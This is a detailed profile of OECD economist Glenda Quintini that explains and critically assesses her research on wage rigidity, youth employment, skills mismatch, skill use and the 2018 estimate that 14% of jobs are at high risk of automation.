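# Glenda Quintini, the OECD's economist of skills and work

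## Who is Glenda Quintini, and how did she reach her post at the OECD?

Glenda Quintini is a labour economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. She heads its Skills and Future Readiness division, which studies how the skills that jobs require are changing and how governments can help adults keep up. Other researchers cite her mostly for two studies of automation. In 2018 she and Ljubica Nedelkoska estimated how many jobs machines could take over. In 2022 she and Julie Lassébie examined which human skills and abilities automation technology can replicate, and an OECD publication of July 2026 still cites that paper.

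By 2018 Quintini had been publishing for eighteen years, first on British wages and later on young people's entry into work and on workers whose skills don't fit their jobs.

### The OECD, and which of its reports are hers

The OECD gathers statistics that let countries compare themselves with one another, and it uses them to advise governments. In a press release, *Job markets remain strong but real wages are lagging* (2026), the OECD calls itself "a global policy forum" and says it works with over 100 countries, far more than it has as members.

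Quintini works in the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs (ELS), the part of the secretariat that deals with jobs, skills, migration and social policy. Its best-known product is the annual *Employment Outlook*. Stefano Scarpetta ran the directorate from 2013 until April 2026, when he became the OECD's Chief Economist. According to an OECD statement that the Italian news agency LaPresse reported in *OECD, Stefano Scarpetta appointed new Chief Economist* (2026), the organisation got better under him at assessing how demographic change, digitalisation and artificial intelligence affect labour markets.

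One economist's share of an OECD publication can be hard to determine, but working papers are easy to attribute. The OECD issues them in a numbered series with the authors' names on them, readers cite them by those names, and the views are the authors' own. *Glenda Quintini*, her page on RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists nine such papers in the OECD's Social, Employment and Migration series between 2006 and 2019.

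Institutional reports are harder to attribute. The OECD's *Off to a Good Start?* (2010), a report on youth employment, was published on the responsibility of the Secretary-General, and its recommended citation is "OECD (2010)". Anne Sonnet prepared it, with contributions from Quintini and the statistician Thomas Manfredi, but only the acknowledgements list their roles. Even a report of this sort carries a disclaimer that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member governments, so publication doesn't mean that all the members agreed with it. As Quintini has become more senior, her name has moved further down the acknowledgements, to the line on who supervised the work.

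Much of her research relies on the Survey of Adult Skills. The OECD runs it under the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, and most people in the field call it PIAAC. The survey tests adults in literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving", and also asks how they use their skills at work and in everyday life, as Michele Tuccio explains in a 2026 report written under Quintini's supervision. The combination is useful to labour economists because the tests measure what people can do now, whereas a diploma records only what they had learned by the end of their schooling, perhaps thirty years ago. The questions about work then show whether their jobs use those skills.

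### Education and first jobs

Quintini has a master's degree in economics from the University of Essex and a doctorate in economics from Oxford, according to *Glenda Quintini*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Before the OECD she worked at Credit Suisse First Boston, an investment bank, and at the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), a research centre at the London School of Economics. The Bruegel and OECD biographies of her give no dates for her degrees or these jobs, and don't make clear which job came first.

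The exact year Quintini moved to the OECD does not appear in her public biographies, but it was probably between 2001 and 2006. Her first CEP discussion papers date from 2000, a CEP paper from March 2001 describes her as a member of the Centre, and her first OECD paper dates from 2006.

### Wages and inflation, with Stephen Nickell

At the CEP she wrote mostly with Stephen Nickell, a senior member of the Centre who also sat on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates to meet an inflation target. In their best-documented paper, they examined whether inflation can be too low for the labour market to work properly, a question that mattered directly to the committee.

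Economists often assert that money wages are "downwardly rigid", meaning that employers will freeze pay but won't cut it. Suppose a firm in a declining trade needs to lower real pay (what the wage will buy) by 3%. If prices are rising by 5% a year, the firm can do this by giving a 2% rise. If prices are rising by 1%, it has to cut money wages by 2%, and if it can't, real pay won't fall by the full 3%. A bit of inflation would then be useful, and a central bank might want to aim for more of it.

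In *Nominal Wage Rigidity and the Rate of Inflation* (2001), Nickell and Quintini tested this with unusually good data. An earlier British study by Smith had used a household survey and found that around 9% of people who stayed in the same job had no change in pay from one year to the next, but Smith put about half of that down to measurement and rounding errors. Nickell and Quintini used the UK New Earnings Survey, a 1% sample of every employee whose National Insurance number ends in 14. People keep that number for life, so the survey follows the same individuals from year to year. Employers must by law respond, and they take the figures from payroll records for a particular week in April. Nickell and Quintini used the years 1975 to 1999, kept only full-time workers, and measured hourly pay without overtime.

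Pay cuts were common, so the claim that money wages never fall is wrong if taken literally. In 1975–76, when inflation was near 19%, about 5% of people who stayed in the same job saw their hourly pay fall in money terms. In 1996–97, when inflation was below 2%, 22% did.

But pay changes do bunch at zero. In the high-inflation year of 1975–76, only 0.3% of job stayers had exactly the same hourly pay as the year before. In 1992–93, when inflation was 1.3%, over 7% did. That year, 9.4% of stayers had a pay change within half a percentage point of zero, compared with 1.7% in the one-point band just below and 3.3% in the band just above. Some employers apparently avoided small pay cuts they would otherwise have made.

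It was harder to find out whether this bunching distorts real wages enough to matter. Nickell and Quintini looked at the share of job stayers whose real pay fell each year. That share depends on the median real pay change and on how widely pay changes were spread, so they controlled for both. They also controlled for changes in the inflation rate, since a burst of unexpected inflation can push real pay below what anyone had planned. With these controls, the level of inflation should make no difference to that share if wages are fully flexible.

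A barrier at zero would lift some people from a small money cut to a freeze or a small rise. That can turn a real loss into a real gain when inflation is very low, but when inflation is 15%, they lose out in real terms either way. So if the barrier exists, it should reduce the number of real pay cuts in low-inflation years but not in high-inflation years, and the share of workers with falling real pay should rise with inflation.

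Averaging four estimates (men and women, national and regional data), Nickell and Quintini found that one extra percentage point of long-run inflation raises the share of job stayers with falling real pay by about half a percentage point. The paper's abstract gives this as a relative increase of around 1.4%, which is easy to misread.

A pay freeze is a real loss whenever prices rise, so a test that counts real losses will miss most people whose pay was merely frozen. The paper also includes a regression on the share of workers whose real pay fell by more than 5%, and a freeze at low inflation does take people out of that group. The effect for men was almost identical (0.45 in both cases), and for women it was larger, 0.40 against 0.25.

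They then tested the explanation by lowering the cut-off further, to real losses of more than 10%, 15% and 20%. There would be no particular reason for the pattern to change if workers were just confused about inflation, but the effect should reverse at the largest losses if the barrier is at zero change in money pay, because a pay freeze when inflation is near 20% keeps a worker from a real loss of more than 20%. The estimates did fall from positive to very slightly negative.

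So the rigidity exists where the theory predicts, but it has little effect. Nickell and Quintini concluded that it was no strong argument for raising the UK inflation target from 2.5% to, say, 3.5%. In the version published two years later in the *Economic Journal*, Nickell and Quintini (2003) called the macroeconomic impact "very modest". The published article had 144 citations on EconPapers, an online catalogue, by June 2025.

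The pay data are about as good as such data get, but the national regressions have only 23 yearly observations each, and in the one for women the inflation effect is not clearly distinguishable from zero. The regional data make the estimates much more precise. Two limits seem more serious. The regressions cover only people who kept their jobs, so they miss workers dismissed because a pay cut wasn't possible, who are arguably the people rigid wages hurt most. Inflation also never fell below 1.3% in these years, so the paper provides little evidence about an economy where prices are flat or falling.

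### Other work from the same years

Quintini's other large paper from this period is *A Picture of Job Insecurity Facing British Men*, written with Nickell and Patricia Jones. It began as a CEP discussion paper in 2000 and opened the January 2002 issue of the *Economic Journal*. Nickell and Quintini drew on it for the wage study, where they sorted occupations into four skill levels. They found that in an average year in the early 1990s, hourly pay fell for about 25% of the least skilled men who stayed in their jobs, compared with 16% of the most skilled.

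Her other papers with Nickell cover standard questions in the labour economics of the time. One, also published in the *Economic Journal* in 2002, examined the consequences of the decline in public-sector pay in Britain. Another, written with Brian Bell, was on the wage curve, the tendency for pay to be lower where local unemployment is higher. With Luca Nunziata and Wolfgang Ochel, they also studied the Beveridge curve, the relationship between unemployment and unfilled vacancies. That paper compared OECD countries from the 1960s to the 1990s, so Quintini was already working on cross-country comparisons, a staple of the OECD's work, before her first paper for the organisation.

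### From economist to head of division

Quintini's first paper in the OECD series, written with Sébastien Martin in 2006, was about the position of young people in the labour market, and she kept working on that subject for several years. The 2010 youth report lists her as an economist in the Employment Analysis and Policy division of ELS. She published papers on skills mismatch in 2011, and then several on wage inequality with Stijn Broecke and Marieke Vandeweyer. By 2018–19, when the automation study appeared, she was a senior economist in the Skills and Employability division.

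She kept the title of senior economist for some time while her responsibilities grew. In 2021 she was overseeing the directorate's work on skills, according to the programme of the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*. The OECD's *ELS Skills Team*, an undated staff page, gives her title as senior economist and head of the Skills Team, with seven colleagues listed below her. The page dates from 2021 or later, because one of the seven joined that year. The OECD's *Glenda Quintini*, a conference profile from 2022, still gives her title as "senior economist".

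She probably became head of division between then and late 2024. Elif Bahar and Marjolijn Moens, two members of the Skills and Future Readiness division, name her as its head in a report that went to the OECD's employment committee in October 2024. Her slides for a talk in Turin in March 2025, Quintini (2025), *The Impact of AI on Skill Demand*, give the same title. The most recent dated evidence is from July 2026, when Georgieff, Martin and colleagues (2026), in the *OECD Employment Outlook 2026*, thanked her, as Head of the Skills and Future Readiness Division, for her comments. Mark Pearson was then acting director of her directorate, following Scarpetta's promotion. Nothing suggests that she has changed jobs since.

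Anyone who looks her up online may well find a different job title. Her Bruegel profile and her page on the OECD's own AI policy site still list her as "Senior Economist".

Her old profiles show how her job description has changed. The page on the AI policy site lists her research interests as changing skill needs, skills mismatch, the use of skills at work and work-based learning. The 2022 version adds automation. According to the current profile, which the OECD uses for its events, her division studies adult learning and on-the-job training "for the AI and green transitions". The division also advises individual countries and helps develop PIAAC and a companion survey of employers about skill gaps.

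She also heads the Global Deal Support Unit. The Global Deal is a partnership to promote "social dialogue", meaning negotiation and consultation between governments, employers and trade unions. Sweden launched it in 2016 with the OECD and the International Labour Organization as founding partners, and it now has over 130 members, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Global Deal for Decent Work and Inclusive Growth*. The Support Unit runs the partnership's work plan from inside ELS. Veronica Nilsson became its head in May 2019, as the Swedish foreign service announced in Sweden Abroad's *Ms. Veronica Nilsson has been appointed Global Deal Head of Unit*. Quintini seems to have taken over some time after 2020. Janssen, Quintini and Marinucci wrote that year's flagship report, *Social Dialogue, Skills and COVID-19*, with staff from the International Labour Organization. Its acknowledgements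 list Janssen and Marinucci under the Support Unit and Quintini only under the OECD.

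## What did she find about young workers and unused skills?

At the OECD, Quintini first studied why young people had so much trouble finding work. On average across OECD countries, 15.7% of young people in the labour market were unemployed in 2005. In 28 of the 30 member countries, their unemployment rate was more than twice that of adults aged 25 to 54. This was despite the fact that by the mid-2000s young people were fewer and better educated than older generations, which should have made them easier to employ.

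In *Starting Well or Losing their Way* (2006), Quintini and Martin gathered new evidence on how long young people take to move from school to work and what their jobs are like. They also looked at "over-education", meaning a gap between young people's skills and the jobs they get.

### From school to a first job

In *The Changing Nature of the School-to-Work Transition Process in OECD Countries*, a shorter version of the same study, Quintini, Martin and Martin (2007) used two methods to estimate how long young people took to find a job after leaving education. For 12 European countries, they counted the months from the end of education to the first job, using the European Community Household Panel, which interviewed the same people year after year. They also used the EU Labour Force Survey to find the age by which half of a country's 15- to 28-year-olds had left education and the age by which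 half were in work. The gap between those ages was a rough measure of the transition's length.

| Country | Months to any job (household panel, 1994–2000) | Months to a permanent job (household panel) | Gap between the two ages, in months (Labour Force Survey, 2003–05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 13.2 | 28.7 | 16.8 |
| Denmark | 14.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Germany | 18.0 | 33.8 | 39.2 |
| United Kingdom | 19.4 | 36.1 | 31.8 |
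| Italy | 25.5 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| Spain | 34.6 | 56.6 | 30.1 |

Both methods put the average wait at over a year in every country. They disagree about which countries are slow. Spain comes last of the 12 in the household panel and close to the EU average in the Labour Force Survey, and the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.38, which is not statistically significant. The Labour Force Survey method also gives Iceland 58 months in 2005, although Iceland had one of the lowest youth unemployment rates in the OECD, so it must be picking up something besides a wait for work. The household panel has small samples, and the calculation leaves out apprentices and jobs of 15 hours a week or less, which makes the wait look longer than it was. Quintini and her co-authors called these estimates "only suggestive". (They also wrote that young Spaniards took almost six years to find a permanent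 job, but 56.6 months is less than five.)

In Spain, eight in ten young people who had a job one year after leaving school were on a temporary contract. These contracts can lead to permanent work because they let employers try out people with no experience. But young people can also get stuck moving from one temporary job to the next, especially as temporary workers tend to get less training.

Quintini and colleagues had no data that followed the same people for ten years, so they built a synthetic cohort. They took 18-year-olds in the mid-1990s, then slightly older people in each later survey, up to 27-year-olds in 2005. The share in temporary work fell with age in every country. It started high in both France and Spain, but by age 27 it was 13% in France and still over 45% in Spain. So temporary jobs mostly led to permanent ones, with Spain as the worrying exception. The Spanish figure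 might partly reflect people who started work late, since the 27-year-olds weren't the same individuals as the 18-year-olds.

Having no job at all seemed harder to escape. About 30% of young Italians who had left education were out of work for the whole of 1997–2001. In Finland, by contrast, almost ten times as many young people were out of work and education at some point in those years as were out of both for the whole period.

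### Sorting careers into types

The average time spent unemployed doesn't show when the unemployment happened. Suppose two people each spend 12 months unemployed in their first five years. One is unemployed for the first 12 months and then has a steady job, while the other has six short spells of unemployment between temporary contracts. They count the same in the average, although only the second person is still struggling to find stable work.

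To deal with this, Quintini and Thomas Manfredi used optimal matching in *Going Separate Ways* (2009), a comparison of the United States and Europe. The method treats each person's history as a string of states, such as "in education", "employed" and "unemployed". It counts how many changes would turn one person's string into another's, then groups people whose strings are similar. This produces a handful of typical pathways and the share of young people on each.

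Countries with strong apprenticeship systems or lightly regulated labour markets, notably Germany and the UK, had the largest shares of "high performers", according to a later column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. Italy and Spain had the largest shares at risk. The column's explanation is that good vocational training can compensate where regulation makes employers cautious about hiring. That is plausible, but comparing a few countries can't separate the effect of apprenticeships from the other differences between Germany and Spain. Quintini and Manfredi presented optimal matching as a descriptive tool. The method is disputed, partly because the researcher has to decide how much each kind of change should count. They also found that qualifications, gender, ethnicity and motherhood affected a person's chance of spending a long time out of both work and education.

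This work overlapped with the OECD's four-year "Jobs for Youth" review of 16 countries. The review's final report, *Off to a Good Start?*, identified two groups in difficulty. The "left behind" had no upper secondary qualification and were neither working nor studying, and made up 11% of 15- to 29-year-olds who had left education in 2005. The "poorly-integrated new entrants" often had qualifications but moved between temporary jobs and unemployment, and the OECD put them at 8% in Europe. It added the two figures to get "at least one in five", which is a little high, since they sum to 19% and cover different countries and years.

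Then the financial crisis hit, and in the two years to mid-2010 unemployment rose by almost 6 percentage points among 15- to 24-year-olds and by 2.5 points among adults. The OECD wanted governments to keep teenagers in education until they had a recognised diploma, and to step in early when young people lost touch with work. Quintini returned to the subject in 2014 with a comparison of emerging and advanced economies. Her automation research also found that young people's jobs were the most automatable.

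### Over-qualified, but not over-skilled

In 2006 Quintini and Martin described over-education as a gap in skills, but most researchers measured a gap in diplomas. In *Over‑Qualified or Under‑Skilled* (2011), Quintini reviewed earlier studies and did a new analysis to examine whether the two were the same thing.

Quintini (2011), in *Right for the Job*, called workers over-qualified if their highest qualification was above what their job required, and under-qualified if it was below. She ranked qualifications on five levels, sorted jobs into 28 occupational groups, and took the most common qualification in each group in each country as the requirement. For skills, she used workers' own answers to a European survey. She counted workers as over-skilled if they said they could cope with more demanding duties, and under-skilled if they said they needed more training to do their present job well.

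A graduate who works as an office clerk counts as over-qualified if most clerks in his country left education after secondary school. But if he supervises two colleagues, builds the department's spreadsheets and reports in the survey that his skills match his duties well, he does not count as over-skilled.

Quintini found evidence for two reasons why an over-qualified worker may not have unused skills. The job may be harder than its title suggests. Within a given occupation, people whose jobs involved supervision, complex tasks, independence or frequent computer use were more likely to be over-qualified. The worker's skills may also be weaker than their degree suggests. In an international literacy survey from the 1990s, over-qualified workers in most countries scored lower than well-matched workers with the same level of education, while under-qualified workers scored higher.

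In 2005, on average across OECD countries, 25.3% of workers were over-qualified and 22.2% were under-qualified. In the 24 countries with data on skills, 33.5% were over-skilled and 13.3% under-skilled. The overlap is more informative:

| | Over-skilled | Skills match the job | Under-skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-qualified workers | 36.4% | 49.5% | 14.2% |
| Workers with the usual qualification | 31.6% | 55.1% | 13.2% |
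| Under-qualified workers | 30.5% | 57.4% | 12.1% |

The three rows are nearly the same. Over-qualified workers were only about five percentage points more likely to feel under-used than workers with the usual qualification. They were also slightly *more* likely than under-qualified workers to say they needed training. Only 8.4% of all workers were both over-qualified and over-skilled, the group that best fits the popular picture of the graduate wasted on a menial job.

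Bad measurement could explain some of this weak relationship. Workers' opinions of their own skills are noisy, as Quintini acknowledged, and noise makes any link look weaker. Her measure of over-qualification also depends on how qualifications are divided into levels. The United States had one of the highest rates, largely because 28% of its workers had a qualification between secondary school and a degree, and 90% of them were counted as over-qualified for being one step above the norm. When she counted only people two or more steps above it, the United States dropped below the OECD average.

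Still, the literacy scores come from tests, and they support the same conclusion. Field of study also made a difference. About 10% of workers trained in teaching or personal care were over-qualified, compared with almost 30% of those trained in social studies. People who had lost a job were more likely to be over-qualified in their next one than people who had quit, particularly when unemployment was rising.

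The literature review consistently found that workers like the graduate clerk earn less than graduates in graduate jobs, but more than the other clerks. Under-qualified workers earn more than people with the same diploma in matching jobs, but less than properly qualified colleagues. The job doesn't explain all of the clerk's lower pay, though. If his skills are below average for a graduate, he would probably have earned less than other graduates in any job. After allowing for unobserved differences between individuals, Quintini found that mismatch had only a small effect on pay.

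She concluded that employers mostly pay for skills rather than diplomas. She also rejected the idea that there were too many graduates, because the extra pay from a degree had stayed high in most OECD countries, and a surplus should have lowered it. Still, over-qualified workers were less satisfied and more likely to be looking for another job, and governments had paid for education that brought little return.

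### Having a skill and using it

Quintini wrote the mismatch papers before the first results of the PIAAC survey came out. In *Skills at Work* (2014), she used the survey to study how skills and their use matter in the labour market. She was among the researchers who showed from its first round that many people do less with their skills at work than their test scores would suggest.

Her way of measuring skill use relies on how often people do particular tasks at work. PIAAC respondents rate this from 1 (never) to 5 (every day), and researchers combine the answers into an index for each skill after checking that they are statistically consistent. *How Workers Use, or Don't Use, their Skills in the Workplace* (2026), an OECD report that Michele Tuccio prepared under her supervision, uses a similar method with the 2023 data. Frequency is easier to remember than difficulty, but the index ignores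 difficulty, so someone who answers short emails all day will score higher on reading than someone who studies one difficult contract a week.

The OECD describes a "broken link" between the skills people have and the skills they use, though "broken" seems too strong. New Zealand does rank 15th in adult literacy but first among OECD countries for how often its workers read on the job, as the OECD notes in the report's opening chapter, *Which skills are used where*. But in a note to its chart of literacy and reading at work, the OECD uses an R² of 0.37 to explain the fit, meaning literacy accounts for 37% of the differences between countries. If that figure is for the chart itself, the correlation is about 0.6, well above zero.

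The evidence on individuals is more persuasive. The OECD found that at least 10% of workers with very high literacy scores in every country were in the bottom third for reading at work. In Croatia and Singapore, about a third were. If the OECD means the bottom third of each country's workers, strong readers in those two countries are about as likely as anyone else to have a job with little reading. This happens in skilled occupations too. Almost a quarter of highly literate health associate professionals, a group below doctors and nurses in the usual classification, rarely read much at work.

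Women use most skills less often than men with similar jobs and test scores, and over the past decade they have fallen further behind in numeracy, reading, writing and computer use. Workers with few qualifications have been catching up with graduates, mostly because their existing jobs have become more demanding.

Workers who use their skills more also tend to earn more. Those who score one standard deviation higher on influencing skills, such as persuading people, earn 7% more per hour, other things equal. But senior staff do more persuading and are also better paid for other reasons, and controls for occupation and education won't remove all of that difference. The 7% therefore shouldn't be read as how much a worker's pay would rise if they were given more persuading to do.

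### Do skills explain American wage inequality?

Pay is more unequal in the United States than in most rich countries. Between 2015 and 2018, Quintini, Stijn Broecke and Marieke Vandeweyer published several papers on whether skills are the reason. The papers are listed on Quintini's RePEc page, *Glenda Quintini*.

Many economists think institutions matter more. A high minimum wage raises the lowest wages, and unions that bargain for a whole industry narrow the pay gaps within it. The United States has a low federal minimum wage and weak unions. The same difference in ability would then lead to a larger pay gap in Ohio than in Sweden, and test scores alone couldn't explain why. The argument was already old when the three joined it, and they subtitled their 2015 paper "Pitching cognitive skills against institutions (once again)".

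Broecke, Quintini and Vandeweyer concluded that skills help explain why wage inequality differs between countries, in a 2017 article in the *Economics of Education Review*, "Explaining international differences in wage inequality: Skills matter". Skills could matter in more than one way. Americans' skills might be more unequal, or American employers might pay a larger premium for skills because they can't find enough skilled workers. A study that looks only at the spread of test scores would miss the effect of scarcity.

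That means institutions could also matter, and the two are hard to separate because a minimum wage directly changes the premium for skill. The 2026 finding that countries with more unequal use of skills also have more unequal wages doesn't resolve this, because an employer who has to pay a decent minimum has good reason to give low-paid staff more demanding work. A wage floor could therefore reduce both kinds of inequality.

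### What is training worth?

In her 2011 paper, Quintini suggested that many under-qualified workers were good at their work because they had learned on the job, and she wanted governments to recognise such learning. In 2019 she published a paper with Priscilla Fialho and Marieke Vandeweyer on the returns to different forms of job-related training, including informal learning.

Economists usually distinguish three forms of training. Formal training leads to a recognised qualification, such as a part-time degree. Non-formal training, such as a two-day course on new software, is organised but doesn't lead to a recognised qualification. Informal learning is what people pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. Studies of training often leave it out because nobody enrols in it.

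Leaving out informal learning can distort the estimates for everything else. If workers whose employers send them on courses also learn a lot from day to day in their jobs, a study that records only the courses will count the pay rise from both as an effect of the courses. Selection causes a similar problem, since employers tend to train the workers they already value and pay well. Survey questions about informal learning help with the first problem, but fully solving the second would require something closer to an experiment, in which chance decides who gets the course.

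## How did she estimate the number of jobs at risk of automation, and were the estimates right?

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US workers had jobs that computers could do within perhaps a decade or two. Other researchers applied Frey and Osborne's automation scores to Europe and got figures as high as 59%, for Germany. The OECD then published a far lower estimate. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), which Quintini's directorate commissioned, put the share of automatable jobs at 9%, both in the US and on average across 21 countries.

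Frey and Osborne had asked machine-learning experts which of 70 occupations machines could take over completely. The experts chose 37, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Frey and Osborne identified three "bottlenecks", or abilities that engineers found hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. To measure these, they took nine items, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. They then used a statistical model to link the nine items to the experts' 70 answers and estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted anything above 70% as high risk.

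Arntz and colleagues objected that firms usually automate tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. For example, many workers in Frey and Osborne's "high-risk" occupations spend some of their time dealing with people face to face, which is hard to automate. Arntz and colleagues used what individual workers said about their tasks in PIAAC, and estimated that the share of jobs at risk ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

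### How the 2018 estimate works

Nedelkoska and Quintini combined the two approaches in *Automation, skills use and training* (2018). They kept the experts' answers and the bottlenecks, but measured the bottlenecks separately for each worker.

First they had to match the 70 occupations by hand to those in PIAAC, which uses a different classification. They ended up with 79 PIAAC occupations, and found no equivalent for a few of the original 70, such as dishwashers and paralegals. They used the Canadian data for this step because Canada had by far the largest sample, over 26,000 people. Of these, 4,656 worked in a matched occupation, and each got the experts' answer for that occupation, 1 for automatable or 0 for not.

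Next they chose ten PIAAC questions that correspond to the bottlenecks. These ask how often people use their fingers with skill, solve simple or complex problems, teach, advise, plan other people's work, share information, negotiate, influence people, or sell things. A logistic regression then found the weights on these answers that best separated the 1s from the 0s. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

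Each x is an answer from 1 (never) to 5 (every day), each b is a weight, and p is the estimated probability that the job is automatable. If f is zero, p is 50%. A negative weight means that doing the task more often lowers the risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini then applied the Canadian weights to workers in all 32 countries, whatever their occupation.

Quintini explained the idea to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle by comparing two mechanics, one who runs his own shop and one who works for a big factory. They share a job title but "perform different tasks", she said in DW's *AI to take fewer jobs than feared, says OECD* (2018), and the one with his own shop may be less at risk of automation.

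Her example is easy to turn into numbers. The weights below come from a replication in Temizel's master's thesis at Delft, *Who is at risk of automation?* (2020), which added two questions, on giving presentations and cooperating with colleagues. The mechanics' answers are invented, so the result is only an illustration.

| Task | Weight | Factory mechanic: answer and contribution | Shop owner: answer and contribution |
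|---|---|---|---|
| Planning others' work | −0.315 | 1: −0.31 | 4: −1.26 |
| Influencing people | −0.170 | 1: −0.17 | 4: −0.68 |
| Teaching | −0.151 | 1: −0.15 | 3: −0.45 |
| Advising | −0.083 | 1: −0.08 | 5: −0.42 |
| Selling | +0.145 | 1: +0.14 | 5: +0.72 |
| Constant and seven other answers, the same for both | | +1.55 | +1.55 |
| **f (from unrounded figures)** | | **0.98** | **−0.53** |
| **Estimated risk** | | **73%** | **37%** |

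The factory mechanic is just above the 70% line and the shop owner is well below it, although Frey and Osborne's method would give them the same score. The selling row is odd because the owner's risk would drop to 25% if he never sold anything, yet selling presumably doesn't make a mechanic easier to replace. The weight on selling is probably positive because the people who sell every day include many shop staff, whose jobs the experts thought automatable.

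### Who has the riskiest jobs

Nedelkoska and Quintini found that 14% of jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70%. Another 32% were at "significant" risk, between 50% and 70%, which they took to mean that the jobs would change a lot rather than disappear. DW reported that the 14% amounted to 66 million workers. The US figure was 10%, close to Arntz and colleagues' estimate and far below 47%.

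The share of jobs at high risk ran from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia. In *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, her slides for a Brussels conference, Quintini (2019) attributed about 30% of the differences between Canada and other countries to industrial structure and 70% to differences in the tasks people do within the same industry. Germany has a lot of manufacturing, and she told DW that German workers also do more automatable tasks than Norwegians in similar occupations, whose jobs have probably already adapted to new technology.

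Risk falls steadily as education and hourly pay rise. Nedelkoska and Quintini found no peak in the middle of the pay scale, where economists had mostly worried about automation because computers had already replaced routine office and factory work. According to the OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018), a 10% higher risk goes with 4.3% lower hourly earnings. The risk is highest for the young, lowest for workers in their early thirties and higher again for older workers. The youngest workers tend to be labourers, waiters, sales staff and helpers, so automation might remove some of the first jobs young people take, which Quintini had studied earlier.

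The people most at risk also get the least training. Quintini reported that workers in fully automatable jobs get 30 hours less training a year, and only about a quarter as much job-related training. The comparison is presumably with jobs that aren't automatable at all, and few workers have jobs at either extreme. (With Temizel's weights, no possible set of answers gives a risk above 93%.) Low-paid workers with little education get less training anyway, so the gap doesn't show that employers hold back training because they expect to automate the job.

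### How solid is the 14%?

The estimate depends on the experts' answers about 70 occupations, which nobody can check against a list of occupations that really are automatable. Frey and Osborne's model reproduced the answers well, but that only shows that the experts were consistent. Some of the resulting scores look strange. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) pointed out that computer programmers scored 48% and developers of software applications 4%, though the two jobs share many tasks.

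The PIAAC questions are also a poor substitute for some of the bottlenecks. None of them covers caring for others or working in cramped spaces. Quintini's slide warned of a "potential over-estimate at low end", presumably because low-paid care and manual jobs depend on these abilities. Some bottlenecks also raise the estimated risk when they should lower it. According to Temizel, people who more often used their fingers with skill got a higher estimated risk in both the 2018 study and the replication. The question doesn't distinguish a watchmaker from someone who packs boxes, so it can't really measure dexterity.

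A less obvious problem is how the weights were fitted. The method is meant to give two mechanics different risks if their jobs differ. But in the Canadian data used to fit the regression, everyone in a labelled occupation has the same 1 or 0, so differences between workers in one occupation are treated as noise. As a result, the fit is modest. Given one Canadian from an automatable occupation and one from a non-automatable occupation, the model would assign the first a higher risk about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Frey and Osborne's best model, which used whole occupations, reached 89%.

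A weak fit makes the headline figure smaller. If the ten answers had nothing to do with the experts' labels, the regression would give every worker about the same probability, close to the share of 1s in the data. If that share were 50%, no job would be above the 70% threshold for "high risk." The real answers do carry information, but the estimates still cluster around the middle, with a median of 48%. So some of the drop from 47% of US jobs to 10% probably reflects noisier data rather than a better understanding of tasks.

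For *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) surveyed 35 Austrian experts on the country's 100 most common occupations, linked the answers to PIAAC, and compared several statistical models. A model that gave each occupation a yes-or-no label put a much higher share of jobs at risk than one that used the share of experts who said yes. They concluded that the choice of model explains most of the disagreement between earlier forecasts, and that allowing for different tasks within an occupation explains much less. The 2018 study doesn't fully fit this explanation, since Nedelkoska and Quintini also used yes-or-no labels and still got a low figure. Still, it is hard to treat their 14% as a correction of an earlier error.

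Temizel fitted the weights to data from Britain, New Zealand and Poland instead of Canada and again found 14% at high risk. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, also got about 14%, from a different survey of 49,000 employees. The figure is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the Canadian sample, but both replications used the same experts' labels as the original estimate, so they don't test whether the experts were right.

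The 32% estimate for the 50–70% band is less stable. Temizel put 51% of jobs in that band and suggested that the difference might come from adding Hungary and Mexico. That can't be the main reason, because even if every job in those two countries were in the band, the average over 33 countries would rise only to about 36%. So many jobs are near the middle of the scale that a small change in the weights moves a lot of them across the 50% line.

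Using one country's weights everywhere also assumes that a task is equally automatable wherever people do it. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge 18,797 tasks under the conditions of 124 countries. When they replaced American conditions with local ones, 43% of the judgements for low-income countries changed from "exposed" to "not exposed", compared with only 7% for high-income countries. The assumption is therefore probably a minor problem for the OECD, but a serious one for anybody extending the 14% estimate to poorer countries.

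### What happened to the risky jobs

Most of the PIAAC data were from 2012, so by 2021 the OECD could look at what had happened since. Georgieff and Milanez compared the 2018 estimates with employment in 38 occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, in a working paper that was the basis for the OECD policy brief *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021).

Total employment grew in every country, by 8.4% on average. It grew no more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk of automation, or in those that installed more robots. Quintini had told DW in 2018 that "job creation is always going to be stronger than job destruction". That was true of these seven years, but many of them were years of recovery from the financial crisis, and they don't show that it will always be true.

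The estimates did better within countries. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. After allowing for age, the time workers had spent with their employer also fell by the equivalent of about a month for every 10 percentage points of extra risk. The OECD called the estimates "good predictors" of employment growth.

That is fair for the two halves, but there are big exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with 50% of their jobs in the high-risk group, yet they were the second-fastest-growing occupation, after computing professionals. Assemblers had the third-highest risk and also grew faster than average. Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons besides automation, such as trade and changes in what people buy.

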